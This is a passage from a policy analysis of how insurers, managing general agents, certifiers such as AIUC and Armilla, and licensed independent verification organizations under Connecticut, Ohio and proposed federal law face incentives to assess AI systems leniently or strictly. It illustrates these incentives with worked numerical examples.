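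Insurers can also ignore harm that their clients can't be successfully sued for. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable. Even with liability, an insurer may save more by paying for lawyers than for safety measures. Suppose a firm causes $1 million of harm a year and victims recover 30% of it. For the same price, the insurer can buy a safeguard that halves the harm or legal help that cuts the share recovered to 10%. The legal help saves the insurer $200,000 a year, compared with $150,000 for the safeguard, but doesn't reduce the harm.

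### Competition for clients

Competition should punish insurers that misjudge risk, but only after claims come in. Until then, the insurer with the most optimistic assessment tends to win the business. Suppose five insurers each hire an honest assessor to estimate the same firm's expected loss, which is actually $100,000. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000. If the insurers add the same margin and the firm takes the cheapest quote, the winning estimate will average about $77,000. It is too low because of how the firm chose among insurers, even though no assessor was biased. A client can similarly choose the most favorable of three audit reports.

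An experienced insurer allows for this by adding a larger margin, but one that wants to grow quickly may not, or may skip the assessment altogether. Schwarcz and Wolff found in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that most cyber insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry instead of examining its security closely. Thorough assessments need expertise that most insurers lack, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers competing for a growing AI market to avoid the expense. Brokers and clients also press insurers to keep assessments light, they write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Testudo's promise to spare its AI customers such audits suggests that this pressure already exists.

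Insurers eventually correct their prices. After a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, premiums doubled or tripled for many cyber policyholders. Insurers had failed to predict those claims despite their strong interest in doing so. An insurer with money at stake has a reason to price risk accurately, but it may lack the data, and it may find it cheaper to raise everyone's price afterwards than to examine each client.

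### Commissions without claims

An MGA can have a weaker interest in accuracy than the insurers behind it, because the insurers pay the claims. For example, an MGA that earns a flat 20% commission could make more money by accepting weak evidence and selling more policies than by assessing applicants strictly.

| | Strict assessment | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $10 million | $15 million |
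| Claims | $6 million | $13.5 million |
| MGA's 20% commission | $2 million | $3 million |
| Left for the insurers | $2 million | A loss of $1.5 million |
| MGA's income if it instead gets half of premiums minus claims | $2 million | $750,000 |

Under the flat commission, the MGA earns $1 million more by accepting weak evidence, while the insurers are $3.5 million worse off. Paying the MGA a share of the profit reverses its incentive and gives it a reason to examine the riskiest applicants most closely, since they can reduce its income the most.

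Profit sharing gives an MGA less reason to guard against rare disasters. If the insurers face a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that would cost them $500 million, their expected cost is $5 million a year. After such a failure, the MGA would get no profit share and might never work again, but it would not pay any of the claims. If it lost ten years of income, totaling $20 million, its expected cost would be $200,000 a year, or 4% of the insurers'. The insurers therefore need to assess accumulation risk themselves instead of leaving it to the MGA.

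### Investigators after a loss

An insurer loses money if its assessor understates the risk before a policy starts. After a loss, the insurer can save money if its investigator finds a cause that the policy excludes. The investigator may also expect many future jobs from the insurer but none from the policyholder.

Homeowners accused engineers of this kind of bias after Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in October 2012. Federal flood insurance covered damage from the flood but not a building's earlier deterioration. Private insurers handled most of the claims for the government and hired engineering firms to determine what had caused the damage. In *Raimey v. Wright National Flood Insurance Co.* (2014), a federal magistrate judge examined the report on a house in Long Beach, New York. The engineer who inspected the house had concluded that the flood caused structural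 damage. A second engineer, who had not visited the house, rewrote the report to blame long-term deterioration. The firm described this as peer review, but the judge called it "reprehensible gamesmanship". The Federal Emergency Management Agency later let policyholders request a review of their Sandy claims and paid many of them more.

Federal money paid the flood claims, so the case does not show an insurer protecting its own capital. A common explanation is that the government could make insurers repay excessive payments but did not penalise low ones in the same way. Either way, the insurer's interest did not depend on whether the engineer was right. One altered report also cannot show how many others were wrong, and some of the later payments may have corrected ordinary mistakes in measuring damage.

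An AI insurer would usually have its own money at stake. In the travel agency example, blaming the provider's model instead of the agency's outdated document would save the insurer $790,000. If it had 30 such claims a year, moving three of them into the excluded category would save it about $2.4 million. Courts can penalise insurers for handling claims in bad faith, but the policyholder first has to discover that the investigation was flawed. That is harder with a language model than with a house, because the policyholder may be unable to recreate the version that failed.

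Insurers and policyholders sometimes both want to suppress evidence. If a victim is suing the policyholder, a frank report on its mistakes could increase the damages the insurer has to pay. Schwarcz and Wolff write that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes do not want investigators to record which safeguards were in place. Trout describes cases in which such lawyers stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings even with the policyholder. Suppressing evidence may save the insurer money on that lawsuit, but it leaves the insurer with worse information for assessing the next applicant. Trout is much more optimistic about insurance than Schwarcz and Wolff, but agrees that fixing this probably requires a change in the law, such as compulsory disclosure.

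### AIUC's place in the chain

AIUC's July 2026 *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board states that AIUC itself issues AIUC-1 certificates, after reviewing the outside auditor's assessment and its own tests. The table shows who does each task, from writing the standard to paying claims, and what they gain from it.

| Task | Who does it | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from researchers, large buyers and companies it certifies | Buyers want a strict standard, but an easier one attracts more applicants |
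| Auditing controls | An accredited firm that the client chooses | Repeat business from the client |
| Testing the agent and issuing the certificate | AIUC | Yearly fees from the client |
| Selling the insurance | AIUC, as an MGA | A payment that depends on the insurers' profit |
| Paying claims | Established insurers | Their own capital |

AIUC is only partly an example of insurer-paid assessment, because its clients pay for the assessment. Its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, explained the business in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Kvist broadly confirmed the interviewer's guess that certification costs between five and six figures. Clients can buy insurance on top of that.

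Sensiba, an accounting and consulting firm, lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors for AIUC-1. Sensiba itself has provisional accreditation and must complete an audit under observation for full accreditation. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that BSI, a standards body, also audits controls. Observing new auditors is a safeguard, but AIUC accredits the auditors itself, and no outside accreditation body checks its decisions, whereas one would for ISO 42001. Sensiba also says that clients work with their auditor throughout the process to identify gaps, so the auditor may later have to judge whether its own suggestions were good enough.

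The interviewer asked how AIUC would avoid the fate of the credit rating agencies. Kvist answered that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Dattani said the insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so large losses would leave it with little or nothing. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business.

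How well this works depends on how AIUC's insurance income compares with its certification fees, and Dattani gave no percentages. Suppose AIUC charges $60,000 for a certificate and receives half of the insurers' profit across all clients. An applicant's real error rate is twice what its test results imply, so its policy has a premium of $150,000 but expected claims of $240,000. If AIUC certifies the applicant, its expected share of the profit falls by $45,000, but it collects the $60,000 fee, leaving it $15,000 better off than if it had rejected the applicant. With a 70% share, it would be $3,000 worse off.

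The safeguard disappears if the client buys only the certificate, because AIUC would then have no claims to pay and would keep the whole $60,000. Dattani expects this to be common, saying that almost every valuable use of AI needs independent testing but only some need insurance. A buyer relying on an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore ask whether the vendor also has AIUC's insurance, and what the limit is.

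*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites Zack Korman's argument that combining certification with insurance creates a conflict of interest at every step. The article also compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings paid for by bond issuers. That comparison is fair for certificates without insurance but too harsh for insured clients, because the rating agencies, unlike an insurer, did not share in the losses. The combination also has the advantage that the people who see the claims can quickly change the tests, while a separate assessor might never learn which of its clients had losses.

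AIUC also has links to Anthropic, a model provider. Kvist used to work there, and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, was among AIUC's first investors, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Dattani said in the interview that Anthropic's deputy head of information security was closely involved in shaping AIUC-1. AIUC may have to decide whether an agent built on Anthropic's model is riskier than one built on a competitor's. These links are not evidence of bias, and people who build models are useful advisers on how to test them. But the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, warns insurance firms that ownership and financing links can create conflicts of interest even when the arrangement makes good business sense. It expects firms to identify and manage such conflicts and to keep evidence that they have done so.

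AIUC disclosed in its response to the Financial Stability Board that it profits from wider use of outside assessments. It said certificates should never replace a bank's own judgment, and warned that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". AIUC's own scheme has this weakness, because AIUC runs the technical tests for every AIUC-1 certificate.

### Armilla's assessments and policies

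Armilla began as an assessor and designed a product warranty and a liability policy while in a start-up programme at Lloyd's. It is now a Lloyd's coverholder, which means that Chaucer and other insurers in the Lloyd's market have authorised it to sell policies for them.

Armilla does not need a public certificate to sell its policies, so it has less reason than AIUC to make a standard easy to pass. Its assessments can help it reject bad risks before its insurers take them on. But like other MGAs, it is tempted to sell more policies, and it works for AI vendors that want someone to vouch for their products. The insurers can withdraw its authority if its judgment proves poor. To decide how much to rely on an Armilla assessment, a buyer would need to know who paid for it, whether Armilla's commission falls when claims rise, and whether the insurers recheck any of its work.

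### Whether insurers reduce harm

An insurer can assess clients accurately without making them safer, but Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers often do make them safer, and can sometimes do so better than governments. Insurers have data on what goes wrong, and one that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can cut its prices and win customers. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, the two authors give the example of a tracking device for stolen cars. Because the device also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, owners buy fewer than would be best for everyone. An insurer that covers many cars gains from some of those prevented thefts, and insurers often give a 20% discount for installing the device.

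Trout calls this view the "regulation thesis", a name that comes from two of its critics, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They argue that much of what insurers do only limits a problem that insurance creates. Suppose an uninsured firm has expected losses of $100,000 a year. Once insured, it dismisses the person who checks its chatbot's answers, and its expected losses rise to $160,000. The insurer then requires automated checks that bring them down to $120,000. The insurer can truthfully say it prevented $40,000 of losses, but the firm still causes more harm than it did without insurance.

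This is consistent with Abraham and Sharkey's prediction that insurers will manage to cover AI liability, because an insurer can make a good profit on a risk without reducing it. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened with cyber insurance, and that it helped companies cover the costs of attacks and avoid liability but did little to strengthen their security.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when firms were taking too little care to begin with. If the firm in the example could not have paid its victims and was already causing $180,000 of harm, the insurer's checks would improve the outcome by $60,000. Trout lists other reasons firms might take too little care, including a race for market share, overconfidence and the expectation of a government rescue. Whether insurers then improve matters depends on the policyholders, the kind of risk, the insurers and the structure of the market.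 Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that harm outsiders, and much less in small losses or harm to a product's customers, because unhappy customers already give a firm a reason to be careful.

The AI insurance now on sale covers errors such as wrong refunds and bad advice. These mostly cause small losses to a firm's own customers, where Trout's framework predicts little benefit. The compulsory catastrophe cover that Trout proposes for leading AI developers fits the framework better. It would exclude captive insurers, which are too dependent on the firms that own them to act as a check. Trout completed the research before joining AIUC and says the company did not fund it.

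Workers' compensation is probably the best evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument. American employers have to buy insurance that pays injured workers regardless of fault, and insurers adjust each employer's premium to its claims record. They cite evidence that this adjustment improved safety, especially at larger firms. That fits their theory, because a large firm has enough claims for its own record to affect its premium. Trout adds that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, but this is less convincing because machinery and the mix of jobs also changed in that period.

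The sceptics explain cyber insurance better. Companies hide many attacks, attackers change their methods, and a questionnaire may show that a firm requires a second proof of identity at login but miss the old accounts it forgot to protect. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, partly credits insurers with making that login requirement common. Many insurers did demand it, but that does not show how many firms would have adopted it anyway or how many attacks it stopped. The 25% discounts that Trout and colleagues report also fit Schwarcz and Wolff's account, because insurers can discount for good security while basing most of the price on a firm's size.

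Trout replies that crude prices can still do some good. If a policy costs $150,000 for 200,000 conversations, a firm that halves its use of the agent saves $75,000, so it has a reason not to use AI recklessly everywhere. But a firm that halves the agent's error rate without reducing its use saves nothing. Trout also says that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. If those scans reduce claims, cyber insurance, the sceptics' best example, will support their case less well.

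Some AI risks are easier for insurers to model than others. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to model crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent. Office agents are more like computer networks, because their mistakes can stay hidden and their software changes quickly. Trout argues that insurers can make up for the lack of data by attacking AI systems in tests, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction. Cyber insurers could have tested their clients' networks in a similar way, but many used questionnaires instead. Cheap tests will help only if insurers are willing to require them and lose some customers as a result.

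AIUC retests certified agents every quarter, while Testudo advertises that it does no intrusive audits, so comparing their claims could eventually be useful. Fewer claims per conversation among AIUC's clients would be some evidence for its approach. But careless firms may prefer the insurer that does not test them, so both companies would also have to publish enough about their clients for researchers to compare similar firms.

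## Rules and payment schemes meant to keep assessors independent

An insurer can ask who paid for an applicant's assessment and what else the assessor sells to the applicant. The answers are of limited use because nobody has measured how much payment biases AI assessments, so the insurer does not know how far to adjust its price. It may learn more by asking for every report the applicant has commissioned in the past two years. In the earlier example, a careless firm that paid for three assessments had a 49% chance of having at least one pass to show. An insurer that saw all three of the firm's reports would find at least two failures about 90% of the time.

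### Limits on what firms and assessors can share

Lawmakers can also ban some of these ties. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI developers to hire an auditor every year and forbid them to hire one if either company has a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the results. Auditors would still have the usual incentive to be lenient, which is to be hired again the next year.

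The ban covers only the two companies. The report only has to disclose any conflicts the individual auditors have. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors who used to work at AI companies may hold shares they cannot sell for some time. The ban might also not cover AIUC's link to Anthropic, because the early investor was one of Anthropic's founders, not the company itself.

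Koivula and Tlaie also warn against auditors who sell advice. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. In the earlier calculation, advisory work tripled what an assessor gained from leniency, from $20,000 to $60,000. A ban on selling advice to assessed clients would remove the extra $40,000. The ban cannot cover all advice, because a useful report has to tell the client what to fix. But the assessor need not earn more when the client follows the recommendations.

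They would also make assessors change clients after a set period. If the assessor in that example could expect two more years of work instead of five, leniency would be worth $8,000 instead of $20,000. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit under the old system, in which auditors hid most violations. An auditor known for leniency can replace each client it loses to the limit with one that had to leave a competitor.

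### Assigning and paying assessors centrally

Random assignment, part of the Gujarat scheme that cut false reports by about 80%, removes more of the temptation. Insurers could introduce it without a law. Suppose a group of them charges every applicant a fixed $40,000, picks an assessor at random from a list, and requires the assessor to send its report to the insurer and the applicant on the same day. Applicants could no longer choose a lenient assessor or withhold a bad result. They could still hide a risky tool from the assessor, or buy from an insurer outside the group that asks fewer questions. The group would also need assessors who understand the kind of system they are testing, and there may be only two or three for the most advanced models.

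Koivula and Tlaie propose that a common fund choose and pay the assessors of leading AI companies. Each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and an independent non-profit would run the fund. A company could not punish a harsh assessor by withholding the assessor's fee. It could still limit the assessor's access, so the plan includes sanctions for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference. The plan's weak point is that companies would join voluntarily. If five companies each paid $30 million, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the money.

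Their precedent is TÜV, the German inspection organisation. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Its members insured their boilers together, so they presumably lost money when an inspector was too lenient with any of them. The AI fund would lack this incentive for strictness, because companies that share only the cost of assessments would lose nothing when a competitor got a lenient one.

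### Repeat checks

All of these schemes would work better if a second assessor repeated some of the assessments. If insurers had one assessment in five repeated at the full price of $40,000, the average cost of an assessment would rise by $8,000. If leniency is worth $20,000 to the assessor and every recheck exposes it, being lenient is unprofitable once exposure costs the assessor more than $100,000. If the chance of exposure were only 2%, that cost would have to exceed $1 million, which is more than many small assessors have to lose.

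The insurer should choose the second assessor and keep its identity secret, since two firms that expect to check each other have a reason to be lenient with each other. A recheck is better at catching an assessor who skipped tests than one who slightly understated an error rate, because detecting a small difference takes thousands of test questions.

### The case for licensed verifiers

Licensing lets governments supervise assessors without running the tests themselves. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary version. A state sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), which develop technical criteria and check AI systems against them. Companies that pass get a seal of approval, and the state may add some protection from lawsuits. An IVO that fails to stay independent of the AI industry loses its licence.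 Fathom expects IVOs to update their tests faster than lawmakers could update a statute. It also expects safer companies to win customers.

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the idea of IVOs with colleagues at Fathom, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the government should not simply fund its own testers. Adequate tests do not exist yet, and she thinks a paid profession would attract the money and talent needed to develop them. Today the strongest independent work comes from small groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and require them to report any important limits on their access. An assessor with that right would have less reason to worry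 about whether the developer will invite it back.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that independent verification would allow insurance markets to emerge around frontier AI. Verification would help insurers most when they cover developers, whose models outsiders can rarely examine. An insurer covering a company that deploys these models would still need to know how that company's own system behaves.

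The main objection, which Weil makes in AI Frontiers, is still that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVOs. Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman have themselves discussed the danger of a race to the bottom among certifiers, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. Fathom answers that governments can revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate in practice, but a similar threat did not keep Chile's vehicle-testing stations strict.

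Fathom also wants states to recognise one another's standards, as they do with driving licences. That would spare companies 50 separate verifications, but it would also let them choose an IVO from whichever state has the least demanding rules.

### What the laws and bills require

Connecticut is the first state to create a programme for IVOs. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot with no more than five IVOs, from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. According to the legislature's official analysis, the pilot replaces a substantially similar one in an earlier bill. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a permanent licence. Both schemes are voluntary for AI companies.

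The FRONTIER Act would set two levels of compulsory assessment. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether that framework is good enough.

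| | Connecticut pilot | Ohio bill | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The company | The company | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | Not specified | Not specified | The developer, whatever the result | Not specified, but presumably the developer |
| Who receives the findings | The state receives data and a yearly report | The state receives combined results and a list of verified systems | The developer, which publishes a redacted report | The government and the developer at the same time; the developer publishes a redacted report |
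| Who checks the assessor | Consumer protection department | Attorney general | No regular check | Commerce Department |
| Legal benefit for the company | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Presumption against liability | None specified | None specified |

In all four columns, the assessed company still chooses its assessor. The FRONTIER Act makes it hardest to hide a bad report, because the IVO must also send each report to the government, at least every six months. The government could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. The bill does not say how often it should do so, and the possibility of a new assessment puts little pressure on an IVO if the government rarely orders one. The bill also does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report.

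Ohio's bill would make it easier for companies to shop around for a lenient IVO. An IVO would have to list the systems it has verified but not those it turned down, so a company that failed with one IVO could quietly try another. An IVO could also start using a new test as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. This would help IVOs keep up with new technology, but one that wanted more clients could present an easier test as an improvement and use it in the meantime.

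The Ohio bill's most detailed independence rules apply to the council that would advise the attorney general on licences. Members could not own shares in AI companies, except through funds, and for a year after leaving they could not take a job with an AI company or an IVO. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for the IVOs to the attorney general, and the FRONTIER Act leaves them to the Commerce Department, so nobody can yet judge how strict either scheme would be. The FRONTIER Act does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

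The texts also differ from Fathom's description of who sets the goals. In Connecticut and Ohio, an applicant for a licence proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, along with the measures and targets, and the state approves or rejects the plan. An applicant can therefore win easier terms before it assesses anyone, particularly if the state has few experts.

The FRONTIER Act defines a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model can meet this definition and still have a high expected loss. For example, a model with $100 billion of expected benefits and $5 billion of expected catastrophic losses would qualify, but the benefits would not reduce the claims an insurer has to pay.

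Hadfield describes the existing laws in New York, Illinois and California as transparency laws. They make developers publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, which in Hadfield's view still leaves developers "grading their own homework". Even an outside audit of such a framework would show only whether a developer kept its promises, so one that promised very little could pass. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds the IVO's judgment for the largest developers.

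The Ohio bill will lapse at the end of December, and the FRONTIER Act when the current session of Congress ends in early January, unless legislators pass them first. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) page, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the federal bill, which was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page shows that a committee held hearings on the Ohio bill in March 2026, with Fathom testifying in favour. California's SB 813, which Fathom also backed, failed this session. Virginia has asked a state commission to study IVOs.

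Connecticut's pilot will be the first chance to see how IVOs behave, but the state has to evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Few injury claims will have reached a court by then. The evaluators could get results sooner by having a second assessor check a random sample of the IVOs' decisions, as researchers did in Gujarat.

### Penalties for false assurance

An IVO will be more careful if it has something to lose from a wrong assessment. The three texts mostly rely on the threat of revoking its licence, but they apply that threat differently.

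In Ohio, the attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was meant to prevent, but could first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. This would punish careful IVOs too. If an IVO verified 100 systems, each with a 1% annual chance of causing such a harm, it would have a 63% chance of facing revocation within a year even if all its assessments were accurate. The attorney general would probably have to grant second chances routinely, which would make the threat of revocation a much weaker deterrent. Connecticut's version is better because the harm also has to reflect a material deficiency in the IVO's methods.

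Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have unacceptable risks. It could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems they might otherwise play down. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for insurers to tell which ones matter.

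The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that resulted from its wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Even an IVO that deliberately misled everyone would owe nothing for damaged property. The bill bans IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but the fines in its section on verification apply only to developers.

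Suppose an IVO earns $2 million a year in profit from a developer and expects five more years of work. If a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the client by 40 percentage points, leniency is worth $4 million in expected profit. If being caught would cost the IVO its licence, worth $20 million, leniency is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below 20%. Making the IVO liable for another $20 million if caught would lower that threshold to 10%.

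Full liability would be impractical, since few assessors could pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe or buy insurance against one. This is a reason to cap an IVO's liability for carelessness rather than remove it. With a cap of $20 million, an IVO could probably buy professional liability insurance, and its own insurer would have a reason to examine its methods.

### What a legal benefit changes

Companies have more reason to choose a lenient assessor when its certificate helps them in court. Ohio's bill gives the largest legal benefit of the three texts. If a verified system injures someone or damages property, the court presumes that the defendant is not liable. The victim has to prove, again by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant caused the injury by, for example, misleading the IVO, ignoring its corrections or acting recklessly.

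Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of injuries a year, which the company would normally have to pay for in full, and the presumption defeats 80% of the claims. The certificate is then worth $800,000 a year to the company and its insurer. Choosing an IVO that passes 90% of applicants instead of one that passes 50% is worth an average of $320,000 a year. If the certificate only earned the company a $37,500 discount on its insurance, that choice would be worth $15,000. The presumption would therefore give companies much more reason than the discount to leave a strict IVO, and give IVOs much more to gain from being lenient.

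The insurer's expected claims fall from $1 million to $200,000, although the system injures just as many people. The insurer can cut its premium, but it has less reason to demand improvements. A $300,000 safeguard that halves injuries would save the insurer $500,000 in claims without the presumption, but only $100,000 with it. Weil and Arnold identify this problem with relying on insurance without liability. If the IVO requires the safeguard before it issues a certificate, injuries still fall by half. The presumption can therefore make people safer if IVOs are strict, but it gives companies a reason to avoid strict IVOs.

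The presumption might also protect companies that the IVO never examined. The Ohio bill requires an IVO to have verified the AI model or application, but not the defendant. Suppose a consultancy uses a verified model carelessly and gives a client a dangerously high weight limit for a shelf. If someone is hurt and the injury falls within the risks the IVO checked, the consultancy could claim the presumption even though nobody assessed how it used the model. An insurer would then expect to pay less for some of its careless policyholders.

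Verification could also create a new accumulation risk. The presumption applies only if a licensed IVO had verified the system at the time of the injury. An IVO might lose its licence because one other system it verified had caused an injury, and the bill does not specify what would then happen to its existing clients. If they lose their protection, an insurer with 100 clients like the one above, all verified by that IVO, could expect claims of $100 million a year instead of $20 million. Insurers should therefore record which IVO each client uses and reserve the right to adjust the premium if that IVO loses its licence.

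Connecticut gives verified companies much less protection. A company may present its verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but the verification creates no presumption in the company's favour. The company cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency. If the evidence defeated 10% of the claims in the example, the certificate would be worth $100,000 and a lenient IVO would be worth $40,000. Companies would still have a reason to prefer a lenient IVO, but a strict one would have a better chance of keeping its clients.

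Neither state's rule would change what insurers expect to pay for wrong refunds, bad customs advice or other purely financial losses, which make up much of the risk from office agents. Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, proposed instead that developers that opt into certification be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer's insurer would save on claims over, say, malware a customer wrote with the model, but would still have to cover harm the model caused in ordinary use.

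### Compulsory insurance instead of paid verifiers

Weil's alternative, compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, is meant to give the assessor a stake in the client's performance, which the bans on financial interests are meant to prevent. The two approaches can conflict, because the FRONTIER Act's ban might stop a developer from using its own insurer, or a mutual it partly owns, for the yearly audit.

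An insurer's stake is limited to the amount its policy covers. The FRONTIER Act classifies property damage as catastrophic if it exceeds $1 billion in a single incident. OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million would pay for less than a third of such damage, and a specialist AI policy with a $50 million limit would pay for less than 5%. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, would rather have a mandate that covers only catastrophes than a broad one with low coverage limits.

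A mandate could also require more insurance than anyone will sell. If the law required $1 billion of cover and insurers offered a developer only $500 million, the developer would have to stop operating unless the government lowered the requirement or allowed self-insurance. Trout's proposal rules out self-insurance through a captive. The mutual Trout prefers might supply more cover, but its members' money would still limit how much it could pay.

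Price competition can weaken assessments, as it did in cyber insurance. Trout proposes that a single specialised insurer cover the few leading developers, so that it would have no competitors to undercut. But Weil's argument relies partly on insurers losing customers to competitors if they charge too much. Overcharging matters less in a mutual, which is owned by the developers it insures, because members can get excess premiums back. However, the developers might prefer cheap cover to rigorous inspections and vote accordingly. The government could prevent that by setting a minimum standard for the assessments.

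Trout argues that the alternatives to insurance "reinvent the wheel", since insurance is a mature industry and governments already know how to regulate it. Governments do know how to make sure that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly. But insurance regulators have much less experience judging whether an insurer has assessed an advanced AI model properly, and would need the same kind of experts that IVO licensing requires.

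Governments could adopt both schemes. CSIS, in a paper sponsored by Fathom, recommends licensing IVOs and preparing a federal backstop. A law could let the insurer choose the IVO and require the developer to pay a fixed fee. The IVO would then depend for future work on the insurer, which loses money when an assessment is too lenient, at least for losses within the policy limit. For larger losses, the government could choose the IVO and pay it from a charge on developers.
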